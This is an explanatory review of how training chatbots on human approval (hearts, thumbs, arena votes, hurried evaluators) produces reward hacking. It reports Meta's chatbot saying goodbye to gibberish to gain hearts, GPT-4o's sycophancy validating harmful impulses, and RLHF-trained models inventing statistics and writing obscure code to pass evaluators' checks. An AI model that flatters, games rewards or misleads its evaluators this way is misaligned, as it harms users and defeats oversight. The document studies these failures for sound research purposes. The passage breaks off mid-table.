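The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users add a heart to only about one message in a thousand, but Meta AI has so many users that this still produces a lot of data.

To check whether these reactions were linked to satisfaction, the researchers looked at whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of first-day replies that a user hearted was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 percent higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7 percent lower. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but those who gave more hearts that day may have been keener from the start.

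The link between hearts and people staying is also weak. A difference of 10 percentage points in the rate of hearts is a hundred times the average rate. The most successful version of the chatbot raised the rate by 28 percent, from 0.1 to 0.128 percent of messages. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an increase of that size would improve the odds of their staying by only about 0.02 percent.

### Training on predicted hearts

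The reward model learned from 1 million examples. Each consisted of a reply, the message it answered, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and whether the user had added a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled hearted replies until they made up 10 percent of the examples. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the hearted reply higher 85 percent of the time. Its average scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

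AdLlama's reward model compared versions of the same ad, but hearts come from unrelated conversations, so a heart may reflect the user's mood or the stage of the conversation as much as the reply. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by discarding one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3 percent less accurate. But people had originally labeled those answers by comparing them directly, so the test didn't reproduce the main difficulty with hearts, which is that they come from unrelated conversations.

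The heart model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

They therefore combined it with two other reward models. One predicted which answers expert annotators would find more helpful, and the other detected unsafe answers. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version of the chatbot, while predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. During training, the chatbot drafted four answers at a time and learned from the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

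### More hearts and lower helpfulness scores

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% | +1% |
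| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% | −2% |

The 28 percent gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to about 19 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

Both heart-trained versions sounded more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their replies stayed about the same length. The researchers had checked this because reward models often give higher scores to longer answers.

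The helpfulness score fell by 4 to 5 percent (0.07 points) at the lower weight and by 16 percent (0.25 points) at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the scores follow that formula directly, annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 52 percent of the time at the lower weight and about 56 percent at the higher one.

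Hearts rose while a prediction of more careful judgment fell, which is close to the pattern that would indicate exploitation. However, adding a third goal also reduced helpfulness from 70 percent of the total weight to 54 percent, so some of the decline might have occurred whatever the third goal was. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, while hearts and safety moved in opposite directions. The more careful judgments also came from annotators rather than users, and nobody asked the users later what they thought of the replies.

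### How farewells became a hack

People often give the chatbot's closing words a heart as they leave. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. This is probably in large part because the user's decision to leave prompts both the goodbye and the heart. But the reward model learned only that the two occur together, so the chatbot could raise its score by saying goodbye to people who were not leaving.

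In one conversation with the version trained most heavily on hearts, a user repeatedly typed gibberish. Each time, the chatbot said goodbye, wished the user a good day and promised to be there if needed. Such replies were most common when a message was unclear or contained no request. The version that gave hearts less weight did not get stuck repeating goodbyes, though its use of "bye" still nearly tripled.

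Farewells can explain only a small part of the 28 percent gain in hearts. Even if a goodbye doubled the chance of a heart when the user wasn't leaving, the increase in farewells from 0.72 to 2.8 percent of replies would raise the number of hearts by only about 2 percent. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. The chatbot could then say goodbye at the end of a conversation but would gain nothing from doing so in the middle.

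### Whether a heart is a sincere verdict

A heart takes slightly more effort than a tap, and very few people give one, so it probably reflects a real feeling. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Warmth is a large part of what people want from these conversations, and someone who seeks and finds comfort has not necessarily been misled.

But a sincere reaction can still be hasty. Users who added hearts to factual answers were rewarding answers they believed to be correct, and most people do not check before reacting. A heart is therefore better evidence of how a reply felt than of whether it was true or useful.

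Even for emotional support, it is unclear whether more hearts mean better replies. In one example, a user said they were having a bad day. The original chatbot offered to listen and ended by asking what was wrong. The reply with the higher predicted score also offered to listen, but ended with reassurance that hard times pass and a list of places to get help. Some people would prefer the list and others the question. Hearts also come from a small minority of users, so a chatbot trained on them may suit people who enjoy affectionate replies more than it suits people who never react.

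### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

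In the update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

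*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that before the launch, engineers narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tested them on some users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users who had liked the model.

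Agarwal and colleagues proposed using return visits to infer how useful a session was. But daily returns and quick preferences both favored HH, the version that OpenAI soon withdrew. People may have been returning for the flattery.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Complaints began right away, and late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

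The restored version, from late March, also had the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had both made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so the reward added in April can't be the only cause. The company went back to the March version anyway because it did not want to lose improvements in math, science and coding.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for approval or sycophancy before and after the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The evidence of considered judgment is also informal, consisting of the tone team's unease and complaints from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

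Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases show how serious the harm could be, but not what role the thumbs data played, because they were not limited to the few days when HH was available.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when live tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction.

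In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions and later let users choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

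Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That goal still gives the company a reason to favor whatever brings people back.

OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, but some of them protested that the newer GPT-5.2 did not understand them in the same way (Fortune, 2026). Their preference had lasted for months, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quick reaction, though it does not show whether the model was good for them.

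### Whether people prefer answers that serve them worse

Several experiments have measured how much people like flattering answers and how those answers affect them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing that flattery from chatbots is common. On general requests for advice, 11 leading models endorsed the user's past or planned actions 48 percent more often than people did. The researchers also collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

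In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute like these and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or agreed with the forum. Those who read the endorsement felt 43 to 62 percent more in the right and were 21 to 28 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the reply higher in quality. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who had read the endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

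In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They rated its answers 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot. The researchers also deliberately used ambiguous real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize, and a chatbot that condemned them would have served them badly. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined disputes,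 where outsiders had agreed on who was at fault.

The ratings were also more deliberate than a thumbs-up, because participants gave them after writing about their impressions of the AI and, in the third experiment, after a long conversation. They still preferred the flattering answers, and they described both kinds of chatbot as objective about equally often. Extra time may not help much when an answer leaves out information a person would need in order to reconsider, and the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

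Agreement seems to matter more than tone. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the replies in a warm, personal style, which had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. So the cheerfulness that Meta's chatbot learned might do little harm by itself. However, training a model to sound warmer can also change what it says. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) found such a change. Its instructions for making answers warmer called for reassuring people and validating their feelings while keeping every fact the same.

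Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees"), describes a more recent experiment by Braiden Hall and William Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. People whose chatbot validated them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one. Each person talked to only one chatbot, so nobody weighed enjoyment against learning directly. Feeling that they had learned more also doesn't prove that people had.

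Other evidence suggests that moderate flattery can coexist with good advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, then made their choice with or without help from a chatbot. The standard chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On questions with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

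Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. It neither brought people's choices closer together, as the standard chatbot had, nor drove them apart. On a five-point scale, participants rated it 0.07 points lower than the standard chatbot for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Yet it made them more certain of their decisions than the standard chatbot did, and it apparently reduced their errors by less.

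These results are compatible if people like validation only up to a point. Training on approval would then make a chatbot more flattering only up to that point, which may be higher in private conversations than in an experiment about investments and sharing money, as HH's success with its test users suggests. Advice about a quarrel also touches on a person's self-image, unlike a stock market forecast.

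*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to examine 1.5 million conversations that users had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, most often because the chatbot validated something it should have questioned. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with potential for distortion than to conversations in general. This is a correlation among people who chose to leave a rating, and the conversations they rated did not necessarily harm them.

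A much smaller number of conversations showed signs that harm had occurred. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it because the words did not sound like their own. Most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. A company that waited for users to report regret would therefore miss many cases in which a chatbot had misled them.

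## Length and formatting in models trained on human ratings

People who compare chatbot answers are influenced by how the answers look as well as what they contain. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the data company's ranking of chatbots, which is based on its users' votes. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20 percent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent of the time. Some of the longer answers may have won because they were more useful. But a model trained on such votes can learn to write more whether or not there is more to say, because adding words, headings and bold type is easier than becoming more accurate.

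### How a slight preference for length grows

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed this process from the ratings to the finished model, using three collections of paired answers. In the first, people had rated answers to general questions. The preferences in the second came from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a site for technical questions. The third consisted of dialogues in which a language model had been told to write one helpful reply and one unhelpful reply.

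| | General questions (human ratings) | Technical questions (upvotes) | Dialogues (machine-written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
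| Win rate against the untrained model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the untrained model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The human raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. Yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question correlated closely with length, and training a model to score higher more than doubled the average answer length.

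To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On the general questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all of the improvement came from writing longer answers.

The reward models relied heavily on length because they had trouble learning anything else. After several passes through the data, they still gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. Their confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, even in pairs where the shorter one had been rated higher. This makes sense if the signs of quality vary from one question to the next, while a difference in length looks the same for every question.

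For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave higher rewards to answers closer to a target length. This did about as well as the normal reward. The judges were language models used in place of people, so they may have favored length too, but they did not always prefer longer answers. On the general questions, choosing the longest of eight drafts from the untrained model gave answers of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 percent, while training for length gave answers of 118 tokens and a win rate of 56 percent. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model had to add more description to reach the target length.

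### Bold type, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to other kinds of formatting. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5 percent of winners and 15.8 percent of losers. Winners also used more bold type and lists. The answers also differed in content, so these figures can't show how much the formatting itself mattered to people.

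The researchers ran a more controlled test on automated judges. They took answers that used a certain format, removed that format, and had each judge compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per format. Since the versions were otherwise identical, an unbiased judge would favor the formatted one about half the time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the formatted version won, counting ties as half a win.

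| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic (a language model trained to compare answers) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| FsfairX (a reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM (a reward model) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |

The paper's detailed counts imply 71 percent, not 75.8, for GPT-4 Turbo on lists. All four judges strongly favored bold type. Emojis and exclamation marks stand out at least as much, but FsfairX gave lower scores to answers with them, so it had evidently not learned to reward everything eye-catching. Zhang and colleagues connect FsfairX's results to the formats common among winning answers in its training data.

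A reward model can acquire such a bias from very few examples. One trained on 71,600 pairs that contained no bold type or lists favored lists 51 percent of the time. Adding about 500 pairs (0.7 percent of the data) in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one raised that figure to 77.5 percent. The same proportion of bold examples raised the preference for bold type from 57.5 to 88 percent. But every added pair favored the formatted version and differed only in format. Human votes are much noisier, so 500 of them would probably have less effect.

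Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model biased in both ways to choose among a chatbot's drafts. As the number of drafts increased, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent.

Training had a larger effect, especially when it was done in several rounds. A different starting model used bold type in 0.4 percent of its answers and lists in 27 percent. After direct preference optimization on a single batch of its own answers, it used bold type in 4 percent and lists in 45 percent. After three rounds, with the model writing new answers each time, it used bold type in 27 percent and lists in 56 percent, even though the reward model had scored the same total number of prompts.

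Repetition matters because the reward model can reward only what the chatbot writes. In the single-batch training, the chatbot wrote five drafts per prompt, and the best and worst became a training pair. If 0.4 percent of drafts contain bold type and drafts vary independently, about 2 percent of prompts yield at least one draft with bold type. At 4 percent, about 18 percent of prompts do. Each round that makes bold type more common therefore gives the next round more examples to reward.

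The three rounds also raised the model's length-adjusted win rate from 10 to 33 percent in AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 judges answers to everyday requests. Its accuracy on school math problems rose only from 76.9 to 80.5 percent, and its score on a programming test fell from 63.4 to 62.8. The model may have improved at everyday requests without improving at programming, but AlpacaEval can't establish how much it improved because GPT-4 favors answers with bold type.

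### Separating style from content in rankings

Companies often cite Chatbot Arena's ranking when they launch models. In August 2024 the group that ran the site introduced "style control", a way of estimating how the models would rank if their answers looked alike. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

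Each β is a model's strength. The four z's measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and each γ is the estimated effect of one of these differences on votes. For length, LMSYS first divides the difference by the total, (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B). A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales each z so that the effects are comparable.

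The calculation can separate β from γ because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If a model, like the others, wins mainly when its answers are longer, the formula attributes those wins to length and lowers the model's estimated strength.

Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's would win 56 percent of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more bold type would win 50.5 percent of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the effect of lists appeared more than three times as large, so much of their apparent appeal came from the length of the answers that contained them.

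The adjustment changed some models' ranks substantially. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, fell from 6th place to 11th, and Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first, so voters were not ranking on style alone.

Style control can correct too much or too little. LMSYS points out that explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes it both longer and better, so the adjustment may remove some of the real improvement along with the effect of length. The first version also didn't account for emojis or emotional tone. When Arena, as the site is now called, added them, models with an enthusiastic style, such as Grok-3, dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

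Scale AI applied similar corrections to its own ranking. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 8th. OpenAI's o3 rose from 9th to 5th when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone, because o3 often returned plain text.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" in its launch announcement, quoted by Willison. That score put the experimental version in second place, but the version available for download was different.

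LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. Its answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had labeled the version experimental, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions.

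With style control, the experimental version fell from 2nd to 5th, while the downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. If the two versions differed mainly in style, style control missed most of the difference, perhaps because it did not yet cover emojis or tone. The experimental version may also have given better answers. The gap is smaller than the ranks suggest because, according to The Decoder, the scores of neighboring models often differed only slightly.

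The downloadable version did better on tests that don't depend on votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The experimental version has no comparable figure, and nobody outside Meta knows exactly how the company trained it. The episode shows that a customized model could do much better in the votes than the one people could download, but not whether careful readers would have agreed with the voters.

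### Rankings in 2026

Style control has since become routine in the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* implies that it was the default for text by August 2025, when the site made an exception for search because style affected those votes differently. Arena was still publishing style-controlled scores in 2026, when a user reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that one new model was missing from the data.

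The leading models' scores are now so close that these corrections matter a great deal. A 2026 list from Arena puts Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 1500. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 6-point lead wins about 51 percent of the time. LMSYS estimated in 2024 that length added about 43 points for each unit of its length measure.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from contests that interrupt an ordinary conversation, and it found two new distortions in these votes. People favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each distortion.

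In June Arena launched a separate ranking for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It is based on behavior such as whether people download the resulting files, retry a request or express disapproval. Someone who downloads a file has at least found a use for it, though perhaps without checking it. In October Arena added a measure closer to fact-checking than to voting, an index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is finished.

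### Whether format bias is a quick reaction

People may have good reasons to prefer formatted answers, so attentional capture by bold type and headings may not fully explain format bias. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for five countries whose names start with S, and a numbered list makes it easy to check that there are five. A longer answer may contain the explanation someone needs. Longer answers also take more effort to read, so a preference for processing fluency would not lead people to favor them.

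Scale AI found that users favored answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that unmeasured differences between models could explain the pattern. In the French experiment on compar:IA, instant answers received fewer votes, but among the other answers, longer waits had no detectable effect.

Automated judges are better evidence that quick human reactions don't fully explain the preference for length and formatting. GPT-4 doesn't see bold type on a page, yet it generally favored formatting more strongly than people did. It could have inherited some of this from human writing and ratings. But Zhang and colleagues found that it also favored emojis and links, which the human voters on Chatbot Arena did not. Those preferences are hard to explain as a copy of the voters' reactions. Reward models trained on the machine-written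 dialogues also favored length, although no person had voted on any of the pairs.

A simpler explanation is that judges of any kind use visible features as a shortcut when quality is hard to assess. GPT-4's verdicts fit this explanation. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gives an overall preference, the winning answers were 36 percent longer than the losing ones. In the UltraFeedback dataset, where GPT-4 first scored each answer separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, the winning answers were only 13 percent longer. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two collections contain different answers, but Zhang and colleagues also think that asking about specific qualities reduced the bias.

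Judges who rely on shortcuts can make serious mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with planted flaws. The judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that automated judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of whether a model behaves as intended.

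### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

If people lack the time to check an answer and rely on visible features instead, a model trained on their approval might learn to pass a hurried check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Three to five readers without a time limit had established the correct answers. The evaluators, 35 freelancers with experience in reading and answering questions, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators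 earned more for correct decisions.

The researchers trained the models with three rewards. For reading, they used one reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another based on judgments of arguments that people had made without a time limit. For programming, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

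| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, evaluators approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After one kind of training, evaluators of the reading task did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators had not become lazy.

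This result meets the test for exploitation better than the heart-trained chatbot or the ads did. Approval from hurried evaluators rose, while correctness, as judged by people who had taken their time, stayed about the same. But these evaluators worked hard for several minutes, so the models exploited the limits of a rushed check rather than a reflex.

Training changed the content of the models' answers as well as the formatting. In the reading task, the original model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it argued for wrong answers. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. In one example, an evaluator gave the made-up figures as a reason for agreeing.

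In the programming task, training made the model's code harder to read, which helped it win evaluators' approval. The code had fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators could not easily follow the logic and relied on their own tests. One of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

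Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their experiment can't show how many of the errors came from haste. Giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough to prevent such errors. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by about 24 percentage points whether the reward was based on Chatbot Arena votes or on judgments made without a time limit. A model can still learn to make arguments that the reward model scores too highly.

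A more direct test would have people rate the same answers both quickly and slowly, then train a separate model on each set of ratings. Agan and colleagues did something similar with film recommenders. Time pressure increased bias in one experiment but not clearly in the next. The models that Wen and colleagues trained were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each. A stronger model might answer more of the questions correctly, but its wrong answers might also be more convincing.

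### Removing the bias

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for length, as Meta did with AdLlama. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of their three datasets because the reward stopped rising. On the third, answers became shorter, but automated judges preferred them to the normally trained model's answers only 44 percent of the time.

They also balanced the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well for the technical questions, where answers shrank from 257 to 148 tokens and judges preferred them 57 percent of the time. For the general questions, balancing left a reward model that predicted human choices only 52.6 percent of the time, little better than chance. For the dialogues, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

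Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to produce a quality score and a format score whose sum predicts which answer people chose. During training, a penalty keeps the quality score from rising or falling with the amount of bold type or the number of list items, which pushes that information into the format score. A developer can then discard the format score.

This reduced the reward model's preference for bold type from 89 to 50.5 percent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 percent. Accuracy on a standard test fell slightly for ordinary chat, from 98.3 to 97.2 percent, but rose for reasoning, from 85.1 to 89.7 percent. An earlier attempt to correct for bold type had cut accuracy on ordinary chat to 84.2 percent. So few answers contained bold type that the penalty was unstable until the researchers grouped those answers together. Deleting every pair with bold type or lists also removed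 the bias, but discarded 57 percent of the data and lowered accuracy on hard chat questions from 71.4 to 64.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues used the corrected reward model only to re-rank existing chatbots, so its effect on the answers of a chatbot trained with it is unknown.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a newer method that corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. The method looks for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and words repeated from the question. It then fixes those neurons, fewer than 2 percent of the total, at their median values. Their signal is then the same for every answer, so differences in style should have less effect on the reward model's scores.

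In one example, a long, heavily formatted answer explains autumn leaves with an invented "autumn hormone", while a short answer gives the correct explanation. FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher before the correction and slightly lower afterward.

The table compares this method with two that adjust only for length. One subtracts a fixed amount per character, and the other estimates the effect of length statistically and removes it. All the results are for FsfairX. The last two columns show how GPT-4 Turbo judged a version of Llama 3 trained on FsfairX's preferences.

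| Correction | Accuracy when the better answer is more stylish | Accuracy when the better answer is plainer | Average answer length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 2,368 | 49.7% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 1,881 | 46.9% |
| Statistical length correction | 59.6% | 80.1% | 1,929 | 47.1% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 2,345 | 51.2% |

Fixing neurons avoids the trade-offs of the other methods, as Shinoda and colleagues emphasize, but it barely reduced FsfairX's bias. FsfairX's accuracy stayed near chance when the better answer was the plainer one, and the chatbot trained with it gave answers only 1 percent shorter. On the same kind of comparison, a second, smaller reward model improved from 45.7 to 47.6 percent. The length penalty reduced the bias far more, but it moderately lowered accuracy when the better answer was also the more stylish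 one. The statistical correction went too far, mostly replacing errors that favored stylish answers with errors that favored plainer ones.

A larger reward model doesn't solve the problem either. One with 70 billion parameters was right 92.8 percent of the time when the better answer was more stylish, but only 52.4 percent when the better answer was plainer.

All of these corrections require someone to name the feature in advance, which is difficult when a model learns to invent plausible statistics. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's faulty programs. When they rewarded correct answers instead of predicted approval, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled evaluators far less often. Developers can reward correctness for programs and questions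 with known answers, but not for most of the advice and conversation people want from a chatbot.

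## Eye and mouse movements as a training signal

A vote records which answer a person chose, but not whether they studied both answers or skimmed them. Eye and mouse tracking can capture some of that difference without asking them, and researchers have begun using both to train language models. People have less control over their eyes than over a vote or a thumbs-up, so a model that learned to attract their gaze could exploit much quicker reactions than those chatbot developers usually collect.

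### What eye tracking records

When people read, their eyes pause on a word, often for a quarter to a third of a second, and then jump to another. The pauses are called fixations, and jumps back to earlier text are called regressions. An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates where the person is looking, 60 to 1,000 times a second in recent laboratory studies.

Researchers could summarize the same eye movements in several ways. Suppose a reader looks at the word "mortgage" for 200 milliseconds, then at another part of the word for 150. The reader goes back to an earlier word for 180 milliseconds and returns to "mortgage" for 120. After finishing the sentence, the reader looks at "mortgage" once more, for 250 milliseconds.

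| Measure | What it counts | Value for "mortgage" |
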